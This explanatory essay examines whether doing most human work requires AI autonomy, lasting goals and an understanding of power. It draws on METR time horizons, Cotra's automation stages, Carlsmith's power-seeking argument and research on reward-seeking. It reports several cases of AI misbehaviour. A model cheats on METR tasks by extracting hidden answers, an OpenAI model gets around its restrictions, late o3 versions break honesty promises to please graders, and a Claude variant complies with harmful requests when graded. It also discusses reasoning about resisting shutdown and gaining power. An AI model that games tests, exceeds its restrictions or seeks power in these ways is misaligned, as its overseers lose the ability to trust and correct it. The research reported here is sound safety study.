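METR's time horizon is the easiest of the three measures to mistake for a measure of autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours are the time a skilled person needs for a task that the AI can complete at a given success rate. A "40-hour time horizon" therefore doesn't mean that an AI can run for 40 hours alone. When the AI succeeds, it usually works several times faster than the person.

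To find the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the human working time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 40 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, b is 1. The AI then succeeds at 50% of 40-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. To find tasks on which it succeeds 99% of the time, one would have to go down to about 24 minutes.

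The last figure may matter most for supervision. A manager who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but one who checks nothing needs an agent that almost never fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more short tasks. Some failures are predictable, however. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who had learned which tasks it always completed could let it do those without checking the results.

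METR also requires that a task not split easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system for a week is a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier ones. Davidson's task share doesn't require this. AI with a one-hour horizon might be able to do most of his small subtasks, but someone would have to divide up the work and put the pieces back together.

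Time horizons have risen fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then METR was running short of hard tasks, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

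METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

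These figures apply mainly to software and similar work. METR (2026) has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. The method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index, because the agents' success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer. The agents can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

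A horizon also depends on people checking how the AI got its results. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon varied greatly depending on how METR detected and treated such attempts. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a score, but a user who left the model unsupervised would have counted some of the cheating as success.

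The November update also included work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

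### How people delegate to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

If agents succeed at just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on this work is around three hours, far below their horizon of a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces, and that the gap is growing. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and a job that takes a newcomer several days may take an insider a few hours. OpenAI's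 researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But these causes alone can't easily explain a more than tenfold difference, and the rest probably reflects how much tidier METR's tasks are.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. They did best at monitoring, which sounds like the most autonomous of the three because it involves watching over a process for a long time.

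Researchers also leave agents alone a great deal. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news article on the same data, reports that agents' daily working time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. At 5.7 agent days, a researcher who spent eight hours only supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work, so most of the work must happen while nobody is watching. But the researchers still choose the tasks and decide what to do with the results, and most of those OpenAI interviewed credited people with the main ideas behind its latest models.

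Anthropic is a similar case. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speedup came from using AI as an assistant. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

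### What happens if the people leave

Productivity figures like these measure how much people gain from AI but don't show how much it still depends on them. In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring that dependence by imagining that AI replaced all the people in a sector and estimating how far output would fall.

For almost all of history, output would have fallen to nothing if people had disappeared. Cotra gives the example of farming, where machines account for most of the output but can't work without people. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their tractors and combine harvesters, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared and left the machines.

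Cotra distinguishes three stages. AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when it can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can only slow down a strong program or make its moves worse.

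Suppose people and AI at a software company together produce 100 units of output a month. Without the AI, the people would produce 40. Which stage the AI has reached depends on what it would produce without the people.

| Output with both | Output without AI | Output without people | Loss from removing AI | Loss from removing people | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | Below adequacy |
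| 100 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 45 | Past parity |
| 100 | 40 | 104 | 60 | −4 | Supremacy |

In the middle row, the company loses 60 units of output without the AI and 45 without the people, so the AI is past parity. The losses add up to 105, more than the company's entire output of 100, because 5 units depend on the two working together and are counted in both losses. The people alone would make 40 units and the AI alone 55.

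If output without people is 0, the AI is like the tractors. It may write nearly all the company's code, but all work stops when nobody decides what to build or repairs a fault that the agents can't diagnose. If output is 104, the company produces more without its people, because explaining things to them and waiting for their approval reduces output by more than they add.

Parity alone doesn't mean that AI can do the work well without people. If output were 100 with both, 3 without the AI and 5 without the people, the AI would be past parity, but removing the people would still cut output by 95%. So it helps to know the size of the loss as well as the stage. Under Cotra's milestone for the full automation of AI research, progress would slow by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff. The company in the middle row, with a loss of 45%, would not meet that standard.

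Cotra thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, because large teams of agents would likely get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She wasn't certain, because agents can already run for a long time, instruct other agents and leave notes for one another, and tens of thousands of them might make a little progress over years. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that.

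Recent data fit Cotra's view that AI can be very valuable before it is adequate. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributes most of the increase to AI. If AI were responsible for all of it, removing the AI would cut the rate of progress by a little under half. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This resembles her comparison on a small scale, but it concerns losing only some colleagues. A team of ten that could manage without four members might still achieve nothing if it lost the other six too.

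Nobody has run the full experiment of sending a company's researchers home and leaving the work to AI agents. Cotra doubts that anyone will when AI first reaches adequacy, because a company whose agents could barely make progress alone would have no reason to do it. The first sign of adequacy might come from a smaller trial, such as leaving a team of agents alone with a copy of a research project for a month and seeing whether they make progress.

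### How much autonomy a high task share implies

Companies with the same high share of automated tasks can get very different results in Cotra's test. Suppose AI can readily do 90% of a company's work, weighted by pay, and people do the rest, including choosing projects and approving releases. If AI can't do the remaining tasks at all, output without people is 0. If it can do them badly, output might be 55. The share is 0.90 in both cases because Davidson's formula doesn't count tasks that AI does badly. An output of 104 would be hard to reconcile with a share of 0.90. If the company did better without people, letting AI take over the last tasks would be profitable, and Davidson's rule would then count them.

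The share of tasks on the list that AI can automate is strong evidence only that AI can finish tasks of that size without help, since that is roughly what the share measures.

As the share of work that is automated approaches 100%, it becomes stronger evidence that AI can work unsupervised for long periods, because AI then has to do the planning and checking as well. Experience with the Remote Labor Index suggests that checking may be among the last things AI learns to do well. A worker, a critic and a scheduler that each run briefly and pass the work along might be able to do long unsupervised work in place of a single agent that runs for months, as long as the system stayed on course without a person correcting it.

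Even if AI *can* do every task, it doesn't follow that anyone has given it authority. Definitions based on deployment come closer to implying this, because a company that has replaced its claims staff has probably let the software approve at least some payments. Companies also have a commercial reason to give AI authority. If OpenAI's researchers had to approve every step their agents took, they couldn't run sixteen at a time. But a company can give agents wide freedom inside a test environment and still require a person's approval before they spend money or change a live system. How much authority AI has will depend partly on law, insurance and how much its users trust it.

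Even if AI can do 100% of the tasks on a list, that doesn't imply it could keep going without people if the list includes only cognitive tasks. AI might plan every harvest and diagnose every fault in a tractor, but the farm would stop when a belt snapped and nobody was there to replace it. The factories that make AI chips and the power stations that run them need physical repairs too. Cotra therefore applies her three stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. AI could reach supremacy in research while still depending on electricians, miners and factory technicians to keep it running.

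## Does doing most human work require goals that last?

An AI system that works unsupervised for a month has to keep aiming at the same result throughout, but it doesn't need any goal afterward. This matters because a goal that carries over from one assignment to the next gives a system far more reason to gather power than a goal that ends with each assignment.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

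Carlsmith models agentic planning on ordinary human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out the safest way to cut down a tree. The planner chooses actions by predicting where they will lead. Carlsmith counts the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero as agentic planners, but not thermostats or forest fires. A program that prints a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chose those words to bring about some outcome.

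The definition is deliberately undemanding. A system can meet it without containing an explicit formula for what it is trying to achieve, and without maximizing expected utility, which is how economists describe a perfectly consistent decision-maker. The system can even consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans. Carlsmith also allows "episodic" planning, in which a system pursues an objective once someone gives it a task and has no objectives before or after.

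An accounting agent that tries to balance this month's books has a *task goal*, which ends with the assignment. If it also tried in every job to make its employer more dependent on its maker's software, it would have a *lasting goal*. Only lasting goals count as coherent, but an APS system can have either kind.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a goal. On one view, a goal is an inner state that helps cause behavior, so an engineer could in principle find it by examining the system. Daniel Dennett defended a different view in the 1980s: a system has goals if people can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Carlsmith doesn't choose between them. For his purposes, a system plans if it does something close enough to human planning to justify the same predictions. He admits that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely reasons his argument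 could mislead. A predictive standard is also weak in practice because two systems can behave alike in every situation anyone has observed and then differently in a new one.

### Why it matters how long a goal lasts

The argument that AI will seek power starts from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith, who calls his version "instrumental convergence", argues that if a strategically aware system makes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect it by default to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. It might acquire money or computing power, try to stay switched on, or prevent people from changing its objectives. He presents this as an empirical claim about most such systems and accepts that there could be exceptions.

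But gaining power takes time, and a goal has to last long enough to repay the effort. Suppose an agent completes one unit of work a day and could double its speed by first spending three days getting access to more computers. On a five-day task this would be a mistake, because two days at double speed produce four units instead of five. On a hundred-day task, it would produce 194 units instead of 100. More generally, if gaining power takes c days and then multiplies the agent's speed by m, it pays off when the goal lasts for T days and

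m(T − c) > T, or T > mc/(m − 1).

In the example, the goal must last more than six days. A lasting goal makes T very large, so even slow ways of gaining power become worthwhile, such as building influence inside a company over several years. It also gives the agent a reason to resist retraining, which it would not have if the goal expired on Friday and the retraining happened on Saturday. Carlsmith notes that an agent also has reason to help other agents with similar objectives, including its own copies. A thousand copies would mostly lack a common cause if each had a different bug to fix instead of one shared, lasting goal.

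Goals limited to a task can still lead to power-seeking when power is easy to get. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. More recently, OpenAI temporarily took an unreleased model offline after it got around its restrictions to finish assigned work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, calls this behavior an early form of instrumental convergence.

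Even an agent with a lasting goal may have stronger reasons not to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

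Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Carlsmith answers a similar objection by pointing out that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, yet most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. His point is that people seek power when it is easy to get. The bank robbery is a harder case for Carlsmith, because that money would also be easy to get and only Thorstad's conscience stops him from taking it.

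Thorstad mainly criticizes theorems meant to show that artificial agents tend to seek power. One, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, assumes only that an agent has some reward function, and shows that rearranging the rewards turns any desirable function into many undesirable ones. Its conclusions are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which fall well short of taking control of humanity. Another, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, models an agent that divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent has no reason to spare regions it is indifferent to, but the theorem can't establish whether a real AI would be indifferent to our region.

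Both theorems include almost nothing about the people who design AI, who will try to avoid such results. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume little about designers, Goal Pursuit holds only for preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

These criticisms succeed against the theorems, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it is about agents that already have problematic objectives. Even Gallow's short list includes preserving one's current goals, which could make a badly trained agent hard to correct. The remaining dispute is mostly about which goals training produces, and it can't be settled by a theorem that leaves out designers.

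### Automating work with services

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model that Carlsmith cites throughout his report, describes how an economy could automate nearly everything using AI systems without lasting goals. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part, within a fixed budget of time and computing power. Building new services also consists of such jobs, so AI could speed up AI development without any system improving itself for its own ends. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could.

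Carlsmith gives several reasons why an automated economy might favor systems that aren't agents. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance AI had reached in 2021, and perhaps the same is true of most valuable tasks. Specialized systems, like specialized factory workers, may need less planning than generalists. AI in 2021 mostly lacked planning or strategic awareness, which might have been a clue to the kind of AI the economy would need. Developers might also avoid agents because they are risky or might be owed moral concern that tools aren't.

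He also warns against inferring how AI must do a job from how people do it, because such predictions have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with very little broad understanding of what is going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

But connecting services can create an agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into smaller jobs for further systems. No single system pursues higher earnings, but together they do, for as long as the company keeps them running.

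A company that builds its planner this way gains some safety. It can replace the third system with human judges, and it can read and change the objective, which is written into the design. Carlsmith expects competition to push people out of such arrangements as human judgment becomes the slowest part. Drexler is less convinced that human oversight has to slow the work much.

### Three reasons to expect agents, five years later

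Carlsmith nevertheless thought that developers would have strong incentives to build agents, because agents are useful, the available techniques may produce them, and agency may emerge as a by-product of sophistication. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns.

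He put the most weight on how useful agents would be. Selling a product or running an experiment means choosing actions for their consequences, often with few chances for trial and error. He would have been greatly comforted if agents had turned out not to be especially useful. Customers have since shown that they want agents. Developers sell systems that take a brief, make a plan, use tools and return finished work, and most of OpenAI's researchers now run several at once. By May 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had a "/goal" command, which Mowshowitz's *AI #168* lists among that week's upgrades.

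However, these customers mostly want agents with task goals, which the customers set and expect the agent to drop when told. An assistant that kept working on a project after its manager canceled it would be a nuisance. Usefulness therefore explains why AI now plans, but it gives developers little reason to build in goals that persist after the assignment changes.

The second reason has also held up well. Carlsmith suggested that the cheapest way to automate many different tasks might be to train general agents and then adapt them, even if some of the tasks didn't need an agent. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind most recent progress. Developers give a model a task whose answer a program can check, have it try hundreds of times, and reinforce every step of each attempt that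 reaches the right answer. This rewards the model for choosing steps that lead to a result. A company can then use the same model to debug a server and to translate a letter, even though translation doesn't require an agent.

Drexler's model fits these systems better in another respect, because each training attempt has its own task and check, much like one of his bounded jobs. Developers therefore directly reward only success at the task in hand. If lasting goals appear anyway, they have to come from the third source, as a by-product. Carlsmith thought that a system trained to predict text might develop internal planning because planning helps it predict, without its designers intending or even noticing it. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of separate tasks might learn one aim that works well on all of them, most obviously getting a high score.

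### An aim that nobody specified

A model that serves its users and a model that tries to score well with its grader, the program that scores its work, will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and tested whether the models' behavior changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that beliefs about its grader guide what it does.

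The researchers had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents that took the new belief about the grader's preferences for granted, then trained the model under study on them. They didn't state the preferences in a prompt because capable models often recognize this as a test. In every document, the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's. If the documents had said only that graders like a certain style of code, a helpful model might have inferred that users like it too.

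For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of a model. One learned that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks, and the researchers calculated

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here R₁ is how often f appears in the first copy's work and R₂ is how often it appears in the second's. A positive gap means the model's behavior favors the grader. Log-odds are useful because a habit that already appears 95% of the time can rise by only five percentage points. As a check, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

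Højmark and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On 14 coding tests, they measured harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over the tests, later versions sided more with the grader in its conflicts with users and with OpenAI's leadership. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

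In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
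|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | About 68 |

Nobody set out to teach o3 to put its grader above its developers, so the fact that it did is strong evidence for Carlsmith's third reason, at least for the kinds of tasks tested. The effect was even clearer in versions of gpt-oss-120b deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. They shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

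Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Fable 5 represents graders internally, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behavior and lowers its reward in training. It seems reasonable, on either philosophical view of goals, to say that some models aim to please graders. People can predict these models' behavior by assuming they have that aim, and in at least one model, an internal representation of graders helps cause the behavior.

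Released models cheat much less than these versions of o3. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan in 25 scenarios, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies cheated at least 10% of the time. Low rates are good for customers, but they don't show what a model's goals are. A model that wanted only to please graders would also stop cheating if it expected them to penalize it.

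### Is pleasing the grader a lasting goal?

A model that tries to please every grader has the same kind of aim in task after task, which makes it fairly predictable. But that aim may not extend beyond the current task, just as a student can want top marks from every teacher without having plans for next year. T in the earlier formula is then still small. Such a model might tamper with its current test, but it would have no reason to spend months gaining influence.

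Højmark and colleagues distinguish this "terminal" reward-seeking, in which a model seeks approval for its own sake, from an "instrumental" kind, in which it seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The instrumental kind usually involves a goal that outlasts the task. They can't tell the two apart in their experiment, because models of both kinds follow the grader while a grader is present.

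An experiment at Anthropic, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, suggests that a model's aims can depend heavily on context. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them badly designed or impossible. It learned to cheat on graded tasks of all kinds. On tasks unrelated to grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it they would grade the response and made a grader clearly visible, it could comply with such requests.

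This model's behavior in ordinary conversations was a poor guide to its behavior on graded tasks, so its goals were less coherent than those of an agent with a single purpose. This incoherence is less reassuring in an automated economy, because so much work comes with a measure of success. An agent whose code must pass tests and whose sales must meet targets would spend most of its time in situations that look graded.

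### Why varied training may matter

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including broad aims of this kind, such as seeking reward.

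Training on more kinds of task favors strategies that work on all of them, as a simplified example shows. If developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can succeed in 1,000 attempts, but if they spread them over a thousand kinds, it can succeed in only ten. A strategy that works on every kind can succeed in all 10,000 either way. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if a model hardly ever thinks about reward at the start, reward-seeking can still become dominant if training is varied enough, and the variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare such thinking was.

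The share of tasks automated therefore has some bearing on goals. If developers raise it by training one model on more kinds of work, they also increase the pressure toward strategies that work on all of them. Building a separate system for each kind of work, as Drexler imagined, would create much less of this pressure.

But seeking reward isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. Commenters on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks too. More importantly, so is doing what the user wants. If graders always rewarded what users wanted, a helpful model and a reward-seeking one would score equally well, and task variety alone wouldn't favor either. If graders rewarded the wrong thing on 5% of tasks, the reward-seeking model would score higher on those. The quality of the graders may therefore matter more than the number of tasks.

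Developers can also train good traits directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating on other tasks, so good behavior evidently spreads across tasks as well. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning what graders reward, since a reward-seeking model would also do well on an honesty test if it predicted that honesty would score well.

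### Consistent aims or a hot mess

If an AI had a lasting goal that conflicted with ours, we might expect its failures to follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors are consistent or scattered. They ran each model on each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. Its "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so 0 means the model always fails in the same way and 1 means its failures are entirely inconsistent.

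The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software and responded to questions about AI safety. The longer they reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

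Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to keep moving toward it. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

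This is good evidence that models have trouble staying on course, but weaker evidence about whether they have goals. On a pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that never passes therefore scores 0, which means perfectly consistent failure, even if it fails only because it lacks the skill.

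On METR's tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts at the mixed tasks, five sixths of its total error would count as bias, though nobody thinks it was aiming to fail. Inconsistent errors are also compatible with a very stable goal, since a beginner at chess tries to win every game but loses in different ways.

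The study also used tasks with clear right answers, for which the researchers thought training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors will make up most of those that remain as models improve and other errors shrink. Højmark and colleagues created a conflict of this kind, between what graders reward and what developers want, and late versions of o3 responded to it quite consistently. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

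Scattered errors may also become less common because customers dislike them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can't average its actions in the real world, where it may not be able to undo the first attempt, but Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help. The critic that improved agents' work on the Remote Labor Index is one example. Newer models can also finish tasks that take a person about a week, which they couldn't do if they kept losing track of the aim.

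### When the task itself lasts for years

How long a goal must last depends on how finely a definition divides the work. Davidson's smallest subtasks may need goals that last only minutes. METR's definition of AGI includes projects that run for months, and a definition that covers all cognitive work includes running a company or a research program for decades. When the work takes decades, even a task goal can last long enough to make slow ways of gaining power worthwhile.

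But no single model has to hold the goal all that time. A company could write its strategy in a document that each new agent reads when it starts work, much as new employees do. The company could then replace the model every few months and keep the same strategy. If the directors changed the document, the next agent would follow the new version.

Civil servants already work somewhat like this. They may spend ten years carrying out a housing policy, planning carefully and skillfully getting around obstacles, and then start dismantling it when a new government takes office. Their work requires them to pursue the policy while it is in force, but not to prevent an election that could end it.

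## Does doing most human work require an understanding of power?

Civil servants have to know what an election could change, even if they would never try to prevent one. They might hurry to sign a contract before the vote, or delay one because a new minister could cancel it. Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" is this kind of knowledge about what happens when someone gains or loses power. A system can have it without aiming for power, but a system that lacked it would struggle to take power on purpose.

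### Carlsmith's test questions

Carlsmith illustrates strategic awareness with two questions a system might answer: what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and "what would happen if I had access to more computing power". A good answer to the first would cover who would notice, who controls the machines and how quickly those people could act. Systems can answer such questions more or less well, so strategic awareness comes in degrees.

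A program like GPT-3 might contain an excellent model of how companies and governments work, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as strategically aware unless it used that model in planning. AlphaGo plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. It can work out what will happen if it gives up a corner, but it can't represent the computers it runs on or the people who could end the match.

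Since 2021, systems have come much closer to having the knowledge. Any current chatbot can write a sensible answer to both questions, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about history, law and management. Carlsmith expected something like this. He thought training on large amounts of internet text was a poor way to keep systems ignorant of their strategic situation, and warned that a system might infer strategically important facts from material people considered harmless. It is harder to tell whether today's agents use what they know.

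### Awareness of power and awareness of oneself

Knowing about power is different from situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a strict definition with three conditions. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognize which of these stages it is in, and know that these facts are about itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with a hypothetical in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns facts about Pitt without learning that he *is* Pitt.

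None of this requires consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as an ability to use certain knowledge, one that researchers can test through behavior, and warns against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

A system could have either kind of awareness without the other. A military planning system might accurately predict the consequences of capturing a port without knowing that it was a program in a test. A small language model might recognize a test question by its style but know almost nothing about what people can do with money or allies. A good answer to Carlsmith's question about being turned off requires both kinds, because the system has to know how people respond to defiance and that it is a program running on machines that people control.

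### Four jobs

Some jobs require much more knowledge of power than others. A translator needs to know that a "chancellor" leads the government in Germany but runs the treasury in Britain. The translator uses this knowledge of institutions only to find the right word, not to predict what a chancellor will do. An interpreter at peace talks might need to know more.

Most of a bookkeeper's work is applying rules, such as the rule that whoever orders goods can't also approve the payment. Software can enforce this rule without understanding its purpose. But suppose a manager splits one large bill into three so that each falls below the approval limit. To recognize what the manager is doing, a bookkeeper has to understand what the manager gains by avoiding oversight.

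Project managers need this knowledge more often, because they depend on people who don't report to them. They have to foresee which department may delay the project because it will lose staff if the project succeeds. They also have to know whose support would overcome the delay, and what a supplier could demand after learning that the deadline can't move. These predictions affect whom managers talk to first and what they keep quiet.

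Power is a large part of the job of a chief of staff, who runs the office of a chief executive or a minister. The chief of staff decides who gets a meeting and which disputes reach the boss, and prepares for a rival's attempt to take over a department. Carlsmith expects people who pursue business, military and political goals to want AI that can recognize and use such forms of power.

A chief of staff normally uses power on someone else's behalf, and an AI in the job could do the same. But the AI could also apply its understanding of power to its own situation. If it can predict how a department might resist closure, it already knows most of what it would need to predict how an AI might resist being shut down. Beyond that, it would mainly need the situational awareness to recognize that people can shut it down too.

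### Why the last few percent matter most

A hypothetical office illustrates how much work AI could do without any model of power. The percentages of working time are invented. They are weighted by pay, as in Davidson's task share.

| Job | Yearly pay | Time spent on tasks that need a model of power | Weight of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | $60,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Bookkeeper | $60,000 | 10% | 0.015 |
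| Project manager | $120,000 | 25% | 0.075 |
| Chief of staff | $160,000 | 40% | 0.160 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** | | **0.250** |

AI with no understanding of power could do everything else in this office and reach a share of 0.75. It could also do most of the chief of staff's work, such as writing minutes and arranging travel. In general, if the tasks that need some ability have a total weight of k, AI without that ability can reach a share of at most 1 − k, so a higher share would show that AI had the ability. In an economy with far more bookkeepers than chiefs of staff, k would probably be smaller, and AI could get closer to 100% without understanding power.

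This argument assumes that we know which tasks need a model of power, and Carlsmith warns that people have often been wrong about what a task requires. Software might learn from thousands of past projects that legal departments cause delays, and schedule around the delays without modeling anyone's interests. That would reduce k. Learning from past cases would work less well for a merger or a leadership contest, where there are few such cases and the other side adapts. I expect any list that covers all cognitive work to include some tasks like these, and AI would need strategic awareness to do them.

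The awareness might belong to a whole system rather than to any one part, as in Carlsmith's example of four programs that together do a chief executive's planning. But whether an automated company can plan around its owners depends on what the programs can do together.

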